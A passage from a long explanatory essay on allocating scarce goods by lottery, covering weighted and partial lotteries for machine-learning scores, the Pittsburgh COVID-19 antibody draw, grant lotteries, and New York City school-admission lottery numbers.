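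An agency could offer early participants the best option once the last survey is over. It could also explain the odds honestly. A Syrian woman who joined in the last week could have been told: "A computer chose your kind of help at random. You had almost a 60% chance of cash, because cash seemed to work better for women like you who joined earlier." Whether she should also be able to refuse the draw is a question for the rules on consent.

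Her odds depended on the recorded results of everyone who had joined at least six weeks before her. To check those odds, an auditor would need the assignment code, which is public, the records as they stood on the day she enrolled, and some way to tell that the records were genuine.

### Who decides what counts as success

The algorithm was designed to maximize employment because that was what the IRC and its donors wanted. This choice could have mattered a great deal to the Jordanians, because cash did not help them find work but did improve their well-being. After two months, it had raised an index of their spending, mood and life satisfaction by 0.10 (p = 0.012). Even an algorithm that perfectly predicted employment would not have favored giving them cash.

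Alex Chohlas-Wood, Madison Coots and colleagues deal with this problem in *Learning to Be Fair*, using data from Santa Clara County, California. They consider a hypothetical programme that would pay for rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing and face arrest. They first surveyed people about how to balance the number of court appearances against equal spending on different racial groups. They then built those preferences into the goal of a bandit algorithm and tested the algorithm in simulation.

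To see why the balance matters, suppose a county has $1,000 for rides to court, which cost $10 each for one group and $20 each for a second group that lives further away. Spending everything on the first group buys 100 rides. Spending $500 on each group buys 75, of which 25 go to the second group. If one ride in five prevents a missed hearing, equal spending means that five more people miss court. Whether equal spending is worth those missed hearings is a question about values, which the county cannot settle through more exploration.

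The Jordan trial gave jobseekers real help, but the organisations in charge chose its goal. The Santa Clara study asked people about the goal first, but its algorithm never had to handle late results or people who distrusted the person asking the questions. An agency could combine the two approaches by asking jobseekers, before the first draw, how much a job matters to them compared with money for food or medical bills. Their answers would not settle what is fair, since a majority may undervalue what a minority needs. But the IRC might have learned beforehand that many participants had little wish for the formal factory jobs the programme was aimed at. In group interviews five months after the trial began, men complained that such jobs paid too little to support a family, and many women said they would rather start a business at home.

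## The proposal to allocate by lottery when machine-learning scores are uncertain

The Jordan trial used chance because nobody knew which kind of help worked best, but Jain and colleagues defend randomness even where an agency has nothing to learn from it. Their proposal applies when a machine-learning model ranks candidates for scarce goods, such as jobs, training places and medicines. They argue that always choosing the highest scores is often unfair, because people with lower scores also have claims to the good, the scores are uncertain, and the same people may lose out every time.

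### Claims and chances

The first part of the argument comes from "Fairness" (1990), an essay by the moral philosopher John Broome. In Broome's theory, someone has a claim to a good if others owe it to her, for instance because of her need or merit. A surgeon's future patients do not give her a stronger claim to a hospital's only kidney than another patient with the same illness has, even though giving it to her might save more lives.

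Broome thinks fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. This is impossible when two patients have equal claims to a single kidney. A lottery at least gives each patient the same chance of getting it, which Broome calls "a sort of surrogate satisfaction".

Now suppose one patient's claim is very slightly stronger. If fairness gave each patient a 50% chance when their claims were equal, it would be strange for a tiny difference to cut the other's chance to zero. Broome concludes that the weaker claim still deserves some chance, though a smaller one. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, repeats Broome's further argument that fairness matters too much for people to draw lots only to break exact ties, because the smallest difference between two claims would then outweigh all the fairness that a lottery brings.

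Jain and colleagues turn this into two conditions. A stronger claim must bring a better chance, and everyone with a claim must have some chance. Selecting the top scores fails both, because everyone below the cut-off has zero chance, however strong their claim. A lottery with equal chances meets only the second condition.

### Drawing for more than one good

For a single good, the rule is simple. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, summarises it as setting each person's relative chance of winning to the relative strength of her claim. When there are several goods, Jain and colleagues give them out one at a time:

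1. Add up the claims of everyone who has not yet won.
2. Give each of those people a chance equal to her claim divided by the total.
3. Draw a winner, remove her, and repeat until the goods run out.

Suppose that Anna, Ben and Cara have claims of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and there are two goods. Anna has a 50% chance of winning the first draw. If Ben wins it, her chance in the second is 0.5/0.7, and if Cara wins it, 0.5/0.8. Her overall chance is therefore

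0.5 + 0.3 × (0.5/0.7) + 0.2 × (0.5/0.8) ≈ 0.84

| Claimant | Claim | Chance of getting a good | Chance if exactly proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.5 | 84% | 100% |
| Ben | 0.3 | 68% | 60% |
| Cara | 0.2 | 49% | 40% |

Anna's claim is 2.5 times as strong as Cara's, but her chance is only 1.7 times as high, because removing each winner from the draw improves the relative chances of people with weaker claims. Exact proportionality is not always possible. If Anna's claim were 0.6 of the total, for example, she would need a 120% chance. The draw still meets both of Jain and colleagues' conditions, but an agency that used it could not truthfully tell people that their chances were proportional to their scores.

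### When claims are very unequal

The philosopher Brad Hooker thinks weighted lotteries are sometimes absurd. Suppose one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save his little finger. If a life matters a thousand times as much as a finger, a weighted lottery would give the medicine to the man about once in a thousand draws and let the woman die. Hooker sees no unfairness in giving it to her without a lottery.

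Piller replies that Broome's theory does not require a lottery in this case. A decision can be unfair because it gives someone with a claim no chance, or because it lets a weaker claim win. If the fair chances are 51% and 49%, denying the weaker claimant his 49% chance is a serious loss to him, and a win for him is hardly worse than a win for the stronger claimant. If they are 90% and 10%, he loses little by being left out, and it would be very unfair if he won. The theory leaves the balance between these two kinds of unfairness to judgement. Piller thinks weighted lotteries are fair overall only when claims are similar, and notes that Broome recommends lotteries for claims that are "equal or roughly equal".

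On this reading, the full weighted draw goes too far. Even if Anna needs the good most, she goes without it 16% of the time. Jain and colleagues accept Hooker's point and propose a partial lottery, with a weighted draw only for the cases in the middle. This is easier to defend because the people in the draw have fairly similar claims.

Moon and Guha (2026) prove in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* that strict ranking can also make the ratio between two groups' chances of getting a good grow without limit as the good becomes scarcer. Suppose the top-priority category contains 100 of the 1,000 people in one group and 10 of the 1,000 in another. If there are places for everyone, both groups have the same chance, but if there are only 110, members of the first group are ten times as likely to get one. If each category instead gets a fixed share of the places, the ratio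 stops growing once there are too few places to serve any category fully. But a large gap may be fair if the first group really does have ten times as many people in urgent need.

### What uncertainty adds

In practice, an agency has only estimates of people's claims. Its records may leave out relevant facts or include few people like the applicant. Jain and colleagues cite a census dataset that researchers use to test income predictions. For 95% of the people in it, the dataset includes both high and low earners with the same recorded characteristics, so no model could reliably tell them apart.

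But uncertainty alone does not justify a lottery. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) proves that a decision-maker who knows all the relevant probabilities can always do at least as well, on average, without randomizing. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 55% chance that Anna's claim is stronger than Ben's. If it always chooses Anna in such cases, it will be right 55% of the time, whereas a draw weighted 55 to 45 will be right only 50.5% of the time.

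One way to avoid this conclusion is to suppose that the agency does not trust its probabilities. If it can't tell which of two candidates is better, any fixed choice could be wrong, while a coin toss has a 50% chance of being right whatever the truth is. Goldberg and colleagues apply this reasoning to larger groups with a method called MERIT, which maximizes the number of top candidates the agency can expect to select in the worst case.

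Jain and colleagues instead argue mainly from fairness. If Ben has a claim, he deserves a chance, even if the lottery makes the agency's choices slightly worse. Uncertainty strengthens this argument because his claim may be stronger than it looks.

### Three ways to choose who enters

Jain and colleagues tested partial lotteries on the 2003 records of 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland who had received no help from programmes such as job training. They measured a person's claim to help by how long she would stay unemployed without it, and tried to identify people who would be out of work for at least a year. About 44% were. In the main tests, a quarter of the people could get places. They measured success by precision, the share of places that went to people who did stay unemployed for at least a year. Random allocation would therefore have a precision of about 44%, while giving places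 to the people with the highest scores reached about 63%.

The simplest way to choose who enters the lottery is to take the people closest to the cut-off. With 10,000 people and 2,500 places, the 1,250 people with the highest scores get places automatically, and the next 2,500 enter a draw for the remaining 1,250. This lowered precision by about 0.8 percentage points, so about 20 fewer places would go to people who stay unemployed for a year.

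Another way is to look for disagreement among retrained models. Jain and colleagues trained 11 versions of each model, each on a random half of the training data. Anyone whom all 11 versions ranked in the top quarter got a place automatically. Everyone else's weight in the draw was the share of versions that ranked them in the top quarter, so a person whom no version ranked there had no chance. The table compares this method with a draw of the same size near the cut-off.

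| Model | Places in the draw | Precision with no draw | Draw by disagreement | Draw near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14.0% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32.2% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 73.7% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

With the random forest, 32% of the places went into a draw among 15% of the people, and precision fell by only 0.2 points, or five places in 2,500. The drop may be this small partly because combining the votes of several models is a common way to improve predictions, which would offset some of the precision lost to the draw. The decision tree's versions gave such different results that nearly three quarters of the places went into the draw. An agency with such an unstable model should replace it before holding any lottery, since the random forest with a draw was more precise than the decision tree without one.

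The last method flags unusual cases, meaning people unlike most of those in the training data. Jain and colleagues flagged about a fifth of the people this way, then took the places that flagged people would have won and allocated them by an equal-chance lottery among everyone flagged. With the random forest, this would put about 25 of 2,500 places into a draw among 2,010 people. Each would have little more than a 1% chance, which is hardly a serious response to anyone's claim. Precision still fell by about 0.4 points, or ten places, so many of the redrawn places went to people they were not meant for.

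The losses in precision are real, because precision is calculated from what actually happened to people, although Jain and colleagues suggest that a lottery's apparent losses may sometimes be an illusion because the scores are uncertain. Precision may also understate the loss to those in greatest need, because it gives the same weight to a place for someone who will be unemployed for 13 months as to one for someone who will be unemployed for three years. Automatic places protect the neediest only if the model identifies them. The test also doesn't show whether the programmes would have helped anyone find work.

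Lottery odds based on disagreement between models would be easy to explain to an applicant: "We trained 11 versions of our model. Seven put you in the group that should get a place, so you had seven tickets in the draw." But they would be harder to check, because an insider could retrain the models until more versions picked a friend. To prevent this, the agency would have to fix the random seeds for the training as well as the seed for the draw.

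### Refusal by every decision-maker

Jain and colleagues also worry about people whom every organisation rejects. They cite a report that more than 60% of the 100 largest US companies get their hiring tools from the same supplier. Suppose 100 people apply to three employers, each with 25 jobs. If all three employers use the same ranking, they reject the same 75 people. If each holds its own lottery with equal chances, all three reject about 42 people on average (0.75³ × 100). A weighted lottery would give a number in between.

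In one simulation, each organisation selected a quarter of the applicants and measured their claims with its own small error. Allocating half the places by partial lottery lowered expected precision by about two percentage points, but with at least three organisations it also cut the share of people refused by all of them by more than 20%. In the tests on Swiss data, small losses in precision also brought much larger falls in repeated exclusion.

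These results depend on the organisations holding separate draws. If the supplier drew once and sent the same list to every employer, the same people would lose everywhere. A lottery also creates no jobs, so it can help excluded people only by taking some offers from people who would have had several. That is worthwhile if each person needs only one offer. But a single employer would choose less precisely and see little of the benefit, so the argument is stronger for a government that runs many programmes for the same people than for one firm.

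Early refusals can also cause later ones. Someone who wins a training place may look stronger the next time she applies, while the applicant ranked just below her falls further behind. Jain and colleagues argue that lotteries can weaken this pattern, because an early advantage no longer determines every later decision.

### What a losing ticket is worth

Cara had a 49% chance and got nothing, so it is hard to see how the chance satisfied her claim even partly. Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, compares such a chance to a can opener given to each of several hungry people before one of them is chosen to get the only can of food. Telling the losers that at least they have an opener would be a mean joke.

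Henning also imagines that you and a stranger are in danger and a rescuer can save only one of you. The rescuer will either toss a coin or save the person whose name is already on a piece of paper. If you have no idea whose name that is, you have the same prospect of survival either way, and no reason to pay for the coin toss. Counting the coin's "chance" as an extra benefit would count your prospect of survival twice. Once you have lost the toss, you would gladly trade the 50% chance you had for any new chance, however small.

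Piller thinks this criticism misreads Broome. On Piller's reading, a lottery partly satisfies the demand for equal treatment, but not anyone's claim to the good. Jain and colleagues, however, describe a chance as "the next best thing to actually receiving the good", which is the view Henning attacks.

Piller's version makes fairness only about how people do compared with one another, which has the awkward consequence that a hospital could treat two patients with perfect fairness by throwing the kidney away. Broome accepts this, but says other reasons, such as the value of saving a life, can outweigh fairness. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, sees a problem with any account in which fairness doesn't itself require satisfying claims.

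Even so, Piller's version is safer for an agency to rely on. The agency can truthfully tell Cara that it gave her claim some weight under the same rule as everyone else's, which gives her a reason to accept the procedure. If it told her that the ticket itself was a benefit, she could fairly object that she had received nothing.

### Criminal trials and exploration

Jain and colleagues do not extend their argument to criminal justice. A court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty, and acquitting one does not prevent it from acquitting another. Because defendants do not compete for acquittals, deciding verdicts by lottery would be unfair. The same reasoning would rule out a lottery for a benefit that the law guarantees to everyone who qualifies.

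They also argue that human inconsistency does not already provide enough randomness. Judges disagree with one another and with their own past decisions, but nothing ensures that the resulting chances match people's claims, and social biases often concentrate the bad outcomes on the same groups.

It is less clear whether an agency that explores can use this defence. In a fair lottery, the odds depend on the strength of people's claims, while in exploration they depend on what the agency wants to learn. In Russo and colleagues' bandit example, two options had each succeeded 40% of the time, but Thompson sampling almost never chose the well-tested one and chose the less-tested one 18% of the time. If these were two types of applicant, and the success rate measured the strength of their claims, a lottery based on the estimates would give them equal chances. An applicant of the well-tested type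 would have good reason to complain if the agency told her it had set the odds to be fair to her.

The two kinds of draw can look alike, however. Under the disagreement method, someone with a very uncertain score gets a chance because some of the models rank her highly, much as a little-tested option does under Thompson sampling. But the lottery includes her because her own claim may be strong, while the purpose of exploration is to help the agency make better decisions about other people.

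One test of a draw's purpose is whether the agency would still hold it if it could not record the results. If not, the agency is exploring, and it has to defend the draw by what later applicants will gain. It could defend exploration as fair only if people with stronger claims also had better odds of being picked. The fairness defence does not work for burdens such as tax audits and border tests, because hardly anyone is competing to be picked for them.

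### A weighted lottery for a scarce COVID-19 drug

In December 2021, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), a health system with 35 hospitals, learned that it would receive 450 doses of an antibody drug that protected people with weak immune systems against COVID-19. More than 200,000 of its patients might have qualified. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes the weighted lottery UPMC used to choose among them.

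A committee of clinicians and community representatives first limited the draw to the 10,834 patients with the weakest immune systems. Each patient got one entry, or two if they lived in a neighbourhood that scored at least 80 out of 100 on a deprivation index. The 1,800 patients with two entries brought the total to 12,634 entries. A patient with one entry had about a 3.6% chance of an offer, and a patient with two had about a 7% chance. Staff who could not see the patients' identities ran the draw with an online random number generator while two members of the team watched.

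The committee had considered offering the drug to whoever asked first, or to patients their doctors referred. It rejected both options because they would not have given everyone a real opportunity and would probably have widened existing gaps in health. Instead, the hospitals searched their own records for eligible patients. They also opened 22 injection sites and arranged transport or home visits for some patients who needed them.

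As intended, the weights increased the share of offers that went to people from deprived neighbourhoods. They received 131 of the 450 offers, or 29%, compared with 17% in simulations of an equal lottery. State guidelines did not allow the hospitals to consider race directly, but Black patients were three times as likely as White patients to live in these neighbourhoods. Black patients received 41 offers, nine more than an equal lottery would have given them on average.

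Only 125 of the 450 patients offered the drug, or 28%, received it. Of the rest, 181 declined, 86 did not answer repeated calls, 46 turned out to be ineligible, and 12 agreed but never had the injection. Uptake was almost the same in deprived and other neighbourhoods, so the double entry doubled the share of people treated, from 1% to 2%. But only 3 of the 41 Black patients, or 7%, received the drug, compared with 29% of the White patients. At that rate, the nine extra offers produced less than one extra injection.

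McCreary and colleagues found that staff reached fewer Black patients by phone, and that more of those they reached declined or had become ineligible, for example by catching COVID-19. They suggest that unfamiliarity with the drug and the cost of the injection also put people off. In a statement from UPMC (2023), McCreary said that equitable allocation was "not the same as equitable receipt".

They also acknowledge wider objections to such schemes. People may disagree about who should have better odds, clinicians may feel that a lottery conflicts with their duty to do the best for each of their own patients, and the system needs good records and many staff. Broome's theory suggests another objection. The hospitals doubled the entries partly because these patients faced a higher risk of infection, which does seem to strengthen their claims, and partly because protecting them would help stop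 the virus from spreading. The second reason is a benefit to other people, so it doesn't strengthen the patients' own claims.

People who lost the draw had further chances. The hospitals repeated it about every two weeks as new doses arrived, and offered the drug to everyone in the group before ending the lottery on 23 February 2022. For most people, losing meant waiting a few weeks, though that could be dangerous in a pandemic. The lottery shows that a large organisation can run a weighted draw quickly. It doesn't test what Jain and colleagues say about uncertain scores, because each patient's chances depended on a simple medical category and an address.

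### When one reviewer's score changes the odds

Under the Pittsburgh rule, a patient whose neighbourhood scored 79 on the index had half the chance of one whose neighbourhood scored 80. Partial lotteries have the same kind of jump at each end of the group entered in the draw. In the Swiss example, someone just inside the lower end had a one-in-two chance, while someone just below it had none. Broome's argument was supposed to rule out such jumps.

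Research funders have faced this problem. New Zealand's Health Research Council began using a partial lottery to award grants in 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation and many others followed. In a common design, every proposal in the draw has an equal chance. One aim is to stop panels from spending hours on tiny differences between proposals. Surveys have found that most scientists support such lotteries.

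Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, show that a small change in one review score can sharply change proposals' chances of selection. In their example, eight proposals compete for two grants. The best one wins automatically, and the next two each have a 50% chance of the other grant. If one reviewer gives the fourth-best proposal one more point, it joins the draw. Its chance rises from zero to 33%, and the other two proposals' chances fall from 50% to 33%.

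They also tested two more sophisticated designs, MERIT and the Swiss foundation's method. The Swiss method estimates a range for each proposal's quality and enters the proposal in the draw if that range includes the provisional funding line. They simulated choosing 10% of accepted papers for oral presentations, using reviews from two large machine-learning conferences. Under either method, changing one review by one point on a ten-point scale could shift a paper's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points. This was the worst case they found after trying every one-point change, so most changes would matter less. But applicants do not know whether theirs is the worst case, and a dishonest reviewer might look for it.

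Their alternative, the Clipped Linear Lottery, makes each candidate's chance rise in a straight line with the score:

chance = w × score + b

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. The value of w sets how steeply chances rise, and b makes the chances add up to the number of grants.

Suppose four proposals score 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, there are two grants, and w is 2. Then b is −0.6, and the proposals' chances of a grant are 0, 20%, 80% and 100%. If the second proposal's score rises to 0.5, b becomes −0.7, and the chances become 0, 30%, 70% and 100%. The second proposal's chance rises by 10 percentage points, and no other chance changes by more than that.

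The price is that more weak proposals win. Goldberg and colleagues measure a lottery's smoothness by a number L, such that changing one score by some amount changes everyone's chances by at most L times that amount in total. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 grants, each proposal has four reviewers, and the funder averages their scores. If L is 1, a one-point change by one reviewer on a ten-point scale can move the applicant's own chance by no more than about 6 percentage points. The expected total quality of the winners, with each proposal scored from 0 to 1, may then fall short of the best possible total by

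20 × (1 − 20/100) / (2 × 1 × 4) = 2

at most, compared with 16 for a lottery with equal chances for everyone. Halving L would halve the largest possible swing but double the maximum loss to 4. Goldberg and colleagues prove that no other rule that is equally smooth can do much better in the worst case.

A lottery this smooth would include many applicants. With L at 1 in this example, an applicant's average score would have to rise by 4.5 points out of 10 to take them from no chance of a grant to a certain one. Many funders would find that range too wide, since reviewers can usually agree that a proposal averaging 8 is better than one averaging 5. Smoothness can also conflict with the principle, built into MERIT, that a clearly worse proposal should never win while a clearly better one loses. A funder can make the draw smaller by choosing a larger L, but then each review has more effect on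 an applicant's chances.

Goldberg and colleagues have not tested whether applicants or reviewers would regard smoother odds as more legitimate. The design does make manipulation less effective, because a reviewer who adds a point to a friend's score improves the friend's odds much less than under the older designs. There, a single point in the right place could give an applicant an extra one-in-three chance of a grant.

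## Lottery numbers in New York City school admissions

New York City's public schools give every applicant a random number, and most families can look it up before they decide where to apply. Taxpayers in the IRS's random audits and patients in the Pittsburgh drug lottery learned only their results. New York's system therefore shows what happens when an agency tells people much more about a draw and does so early.

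In last year's round, about 68,000 eighth graders applied to 700 high school programmes. Of these students, 58% got an offer from their first choice and 82% from one of their top three, according to *The high school hunt* (Zimmer, 2026). Lucy Griffith, a 13-year-old from Brooklyn who applied this autumn, drew a lottery number worse than about 86% of the others. Her mother told Gould (2026), in *'Hunger Games' vs. 'hidden gems'*, that most parents ask what they want from a school, but she had to ask, "What schools can she get into?" She toured 27 schools in six weeks.

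### How the match works

The city matches children to schools by deferred acceptance, an algorithm it adapted from the system that places new American doctors in hospitals. The algorithm uses each family's ranking of schools, each school's priorities and one random number per child. A school might give priority to children from its own borough or to those with high grades. Everyone in the first priority group gets an offer before anyone in the next, and the random number matters only when a group has more applicants than there are seats left. NYC Public Schools' *Random Numbers in Admissions* gives the example of a school with 15 seats and 20 applicants that gives priority to Brooklyn residents. The ten applicants from Brooklyn all get in, and the random numbers determine which of the other ten get the last five seats.

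The algorithm runs like this:

1. Each child applies to the first school on her list.
2. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the strongest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest.
3. Each rejected child applies to the next school on her list, which compares her with the children it has kept and may drop one of them to make room.
4. This continues until every child has a place or has run out of schools. Only then do the provisional places become offers.

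Suppose that two schools, Park and Lake, have one seat each and no priority groups. Maya and Leo both prefer Park to Lake, and Omar prefers Lake to Park. Maya's number begins with 2, Leo's with 7 and Omar's with C, and numbers starting with digits come before those starting with letters. Park keeps Maya and rejects Leo, while Lake keeps Omar. Leo then applies to Lake, which takes him and drops Omar, because 7 comes before C. Omar applies to Park, but Maya's number is better than his, so he gets no seat. Only the lottery numbers decided between the two boys, though the result looks like a mistake because Omar was the only child who put Lake first and Leo preferred Park.

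Because places stay provisional, Leo lost nothing by trying for Park first. Families should therefore list schools in their true order of preference, whatever their lottery number. But if they can't list every school, the number may affect which ones are worth including.

### A code that few parents could read

The lottery number used to be mainly a tie-breaker. During the pandemic, the state cancelled its tests and many schools stopped giving grades, so the city began filling all its middle schools and some selective high schools by lottery. In 2021, nearly 5,000 high school applicants, or 7%, got none of their 12 choices. In one Manhattan district, 18% got none.

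Parents asked the city to show them the lottery numbers. Marian, a Rutgers University computer scientist who worked with the parents, describes what followed in *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability through Crowdsourcing* (2023). The city first said that the numbers were "truly random", but that it could not share them because families would not understand such long strings of letters and digits. A parents' group then organised requests under the state's freedom of information law, and the city agreed to email the numbers after the spring 2021 match.

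In early 2022, the numbers appeared in the city's application portal shortly before the high school deadline. Szuflita pointed out in *nyc high school lottery advice* that the city's website still said it assigned them after applications closed. Epicenter NYC reported that the city had released the numbers in response to the information requests and demands for transparency. From that autumn, middle and high school applicants could see their numbers early in the application season.

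A typical number is 6ba829b3-fa99-4752-a931-2119fb0c1fea. It is in hexadecimal, which has 16 digits: 0 to 9, then A to F for 10 to 15. The first two characters are enough to work out roughly how many applicants have better numbers:

share with better numbers ≈ (16 × first digit + second digit) / 256

This number gives (16 × 6 + 11) / 256, or 42%. A number beginning with DC gives 86%, which was Lucy's position.

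The city refused to give out percentiles, saying it could not calculate a child's rank until applications had closed. That is true of exact ranks, but with 68,000 applicants an estimate is typically off by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Even at a school with 600 applicants, the estimate was usually within about two points in Marian's simulations. The other 30 characters of the code have almost no effect on anyone's admission, but they made people suspicious. Some parents online were convinced that the code contained information about a child's school or background. A percentile would have been more useful to families and easier to trust.

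### Four parts of an explanation

A full explanation of a decision made by chance tells a person that chance played a part and why, what her odds were, what number she drew, and how she can know that the draw was honest. New York families get the following:

| Part of the explanation | High school | Middle school | Kindergarten and younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| That chance is used, and why | On the city's website | On the city's website | On the city's website |
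| The odds | An estimate for most programmes, before applying | Only general information about demand | Only general information about demand |
| The number drawn | After starting an application | After starting an application | After the deadline |
| Proof of an honest draw | Computer code, but no way to check the draw | Computer code, but no way to check the draw | Computer code, but no way to check the draw |

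A child's chance at a particular school depends on her lottery number, the school's priorities and where the children ahead of her end up. In an example from NYC Public Schools, a child is 75th on a school's list, but 30 of the children ahead of her get places they prefer elsewhere, so she is effectively 45th. Gould writes that 86% of applicants would get a place before Lucy, but that would be true only if every school admitted children by number alone.

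Since 2024, the portal has also shown high school applicants whether their chance at each programme is low, medium or high. NYC Public Schools' *Chances of an Offer* explains that economists linked to an MIT laboratory reran the previous year's match 1,000 times with small changes and counted how often each kind of applicant got an offer. A low chance means about 1% and a high one about 99%. About half of the children with a medium chance get an offer, but an individual child's chance could be well above or below that.

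The tool gives no estimate for programmes that use auditions, essays or similar assessments, although families with bad numbers often put their hopes in them. Lucy prepared drawings, monologues and essays to improve her chances. In 2022, many applicants to Beacon High School, one of the city's most popular, hoped that a strong essay would make up for a bad number. Marian surveyed families and found that applicants needed both a perfect score and a number in about the best 43%. Another school gave full marks to everyone who handed in an essay, so the number decided who got in. Only applicants with numbers in about the best quarter were admitted, and the others wrote essays that could not have helped them.

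After a rejection, the most useful fact is the cut-off, which is the worst lottery number among the students admitted. A school could tell a child whose number began with DC that the last child admitted from the same priority group had one beginning with 6E. In 2021, the city refused a request for every school's cut-off because it had no such list and would have had to write new code to produce one. Marian asked families to report their numbers and results so she could estimate the cut-offs herself. A form titled *2025 NYC HS Admission Lottery Results* was still collecting the same information for the 2025 match.

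There is little proof that the draw is honest. The city publishes the code that generates the lottery numbers, and the code takes no information about the child. But outsiders can't confirm that the match used the numbers this code produced.

### Drawing again until the number is good

Once families could see their lottery numbers, some had a reason to look for better ones. In April 2022, the New York Post reported that parents who cancelled and restarted an application got a new number. The city denied that this was a glitch but said it would fix the issue. In a letter published on a market-design blog as *More on NYC school choice lotteries* (2022), Marian suggested that the system assigned numbers to applications rather than children, which would have been harmless while the numbers were secret.

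In December 2025, the city stopped showing the youngest applicants their lottery numbers before the deadline. The enrolment office told Szarf that it wanted to prevent people from creating several accounts to compare numbers (*Alert! Update in Application Process for 3-K Prek and K*, 2025). A parent who opened five accounts and kept the best number would, on average, have only 17% of applicants ahead of her child instead of 50%. An official who tries one seed after another gains in the same way, but here applicants could do it themselves. Hiding the numbers until the deadline does these families little harm, because they can list as many schools as they like and should rank them in the same order whatever their number.

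### Who gains from knowing

Families do not always use the numbers well. In a study of disclosure discussed below, Naghizadeh and Wang quote a press report about a Manhattan mother who decided to move more desirable schools to the top of her list after seeing that her daughter had a good number. If her daughter preferred those schools, they should have been at the top already.

Better-informed families may have gained from disclosure. In 2023, applicants could see their numbers from the start of the season and look up Marian's estimated cut-offs. Only 1.5% of the 647 families who answered her survey that year got no offer, compared with 8% of 253 the year before. But only about 9% of respondents had low incomes, compared with roughly 72% of all applicants, and people who follow admissions closely enough to answer such a survey probably choose schools more carefully. Marian was unsure whether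 the numbers had made the difference. Even if they had, some of the seats these families won might otherwise have gone to children whose parents could not read the code.

Some parents now pay thousands of dollars for tutors and application advisers. Elise Boykin, who works at a Manhattan middle school, told Gould that many students go through the process by themselves. In an essay for Chalkbeat, one mother wrote that it felt unfair for her son to benefit because she had the time and energy to master the system. The city says it has translated more of the portal, added school fairs and tours, and trained counsellors. The chance estimates should also help, since families can use them without understanding hexadecimal numbers.

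Marian suggests that disclosure could also help disadvantaged children, because a good lottery number might encourage some of them to apply to popular schools they would otherwise have ruled out. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### When knowing the numbers makes matches worse

Suppose three children can each apply to only one of three schools with one place each, and all prefer the same school. If they don't know their lottery numbers, they may all apply there, and two will get no place. If they do know, the child with the second-best number can see that the favourite will be full and apply to her second choice, and the last child can apply to the third school. Earlier research had proved that revealing the numbers always places more children if they all rank the schools in the same order.

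Naghizadeh and Wang (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Information*, drop the assumption of identical rankings, which is unrealistic because a city where everyone agreed would have no need to ask for preferences. They also take into account how much each child wants each school. In their main example, there are three schools with one seat each, and three children who can each apply to one school. All the children rank the schools in the same order, but there are two types of child:

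| Type | Share of children | Value of school 1 | Value of school 2 | Value of school 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 80% | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Flexible | 20% | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

If the lottery numbers are hidden, selective children apply to school 1 and flexible children apply to school 2 to avoid competition. If the numbers are public, a flexible child with the best number takes school 1, and a selective child may end up at a school she hardly values. The table shows the average results, including those for a policy of telling children only whether their number is one of the best two.

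| What children know | Share placed | Total value to those placed |
|---|---|---|
| Their exact number | 100% | 1.00 |
| Whether it is one of the best two | 67% | 1.01 |
| Nothing | 49% | 1.13 |

Hiding the lottery numbers produces the highest total value but leaves about half the children without a school, so a city that has to educate everyone would have good reason to reveal them. But Naghizadeh and Wang prove that when children rank schools differently, hiding the numbers can also place more children than revealing them does, about 4% more in the case they construct. In other cases, revealing the numbers places many times more, so the proof does not show which policy is better for a real city.

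The results also don't improve steadily as children learn more about their lottery numbers. Even if everyone ranks the schools in the same order, fewer children may get a place when they know roughly where they stand in the lottery than when they know nothing about it. This matters in New York, where a parent who can read only the first character of a lottery number knows only roughly where her child stands.

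Naghizadeh and Wang also simulated longer lists, with half the schools more popular than the rest. In one simulation, all students moderately preferred the popular schools and could list 12 schools. Revealing the numbers helped overall, and students with the worst 30% of numbers gained noticeably because they listed more schools they could get into. Lucy's number would put her in this group. In another simulation, half the students wanted only popular schools and the other half barely cared which kind they got. Revealing the numbers slightly helped the students who barely cared, but it hurt those who wanted only popular schools much more.

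The difference between the two policies generally shrinks as families rank more schools, and disappears if everyone ranks every school. New York dropped its limit of 12 high school choices in 2024, so disclosing lottery numbers probably distorts the match less now than it did in 2022, although no family can research 400 schools.

The model leaves out priority groups and assumes that families work out the best possible strategy. It also omits the time they spend visiting schools, one of Marian's main reasons for wanting early disclosure. Its results give other cities a reason to run simulations on their own data before copying New York, but they are not evidence that disclosure has made New York's matches worse.

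### One number or many

A child with a bad lottery number has it at every school that uses the lottery. This angers many parents, who think a separate draw for each school would be fairer. With 12 independent draws, a child would have an 84% chance of getting at least one number in the best 14%. But the other applicants would get 12 draws too, and her good number might be at a school she doesn't much want.

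In the example with Park and Lake, separate draws give each child the same chance of a seat as before, but a lower chance of getting her first choice:

| Child | First choice, one number | First choice, separate draws | No seat, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 50% | 42% | 33% |
| Leo | 50% | 42% | 33% |
| Omar | 67% | 50% | 33% |

One time in six, separate draws give both seats to children who would rather swap. For instance, Leo might win at Lake and Omar at Park, although each prefers the other's school. A single number prevents this in the example because whichever of them has the better number chooses first. Marian reports similar findings from research on larger matches, where a single number slightly improves children's chances of getting their first choice and leaves about as many without an offer as separate draws do.

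Separate draws made more sense for the employers that Jain and colleagues studied, because one applicant could win several job offers while others got none. In the school match, each child can hold only one seat, so separate draws don't free up places for others. Neither system can make up for a shortage of good schools. Jennifer Jennings, a sociologist at Princeton University, told Gould that the process was like musical chairs and argued that a public system should give everyone "an excellent seat".

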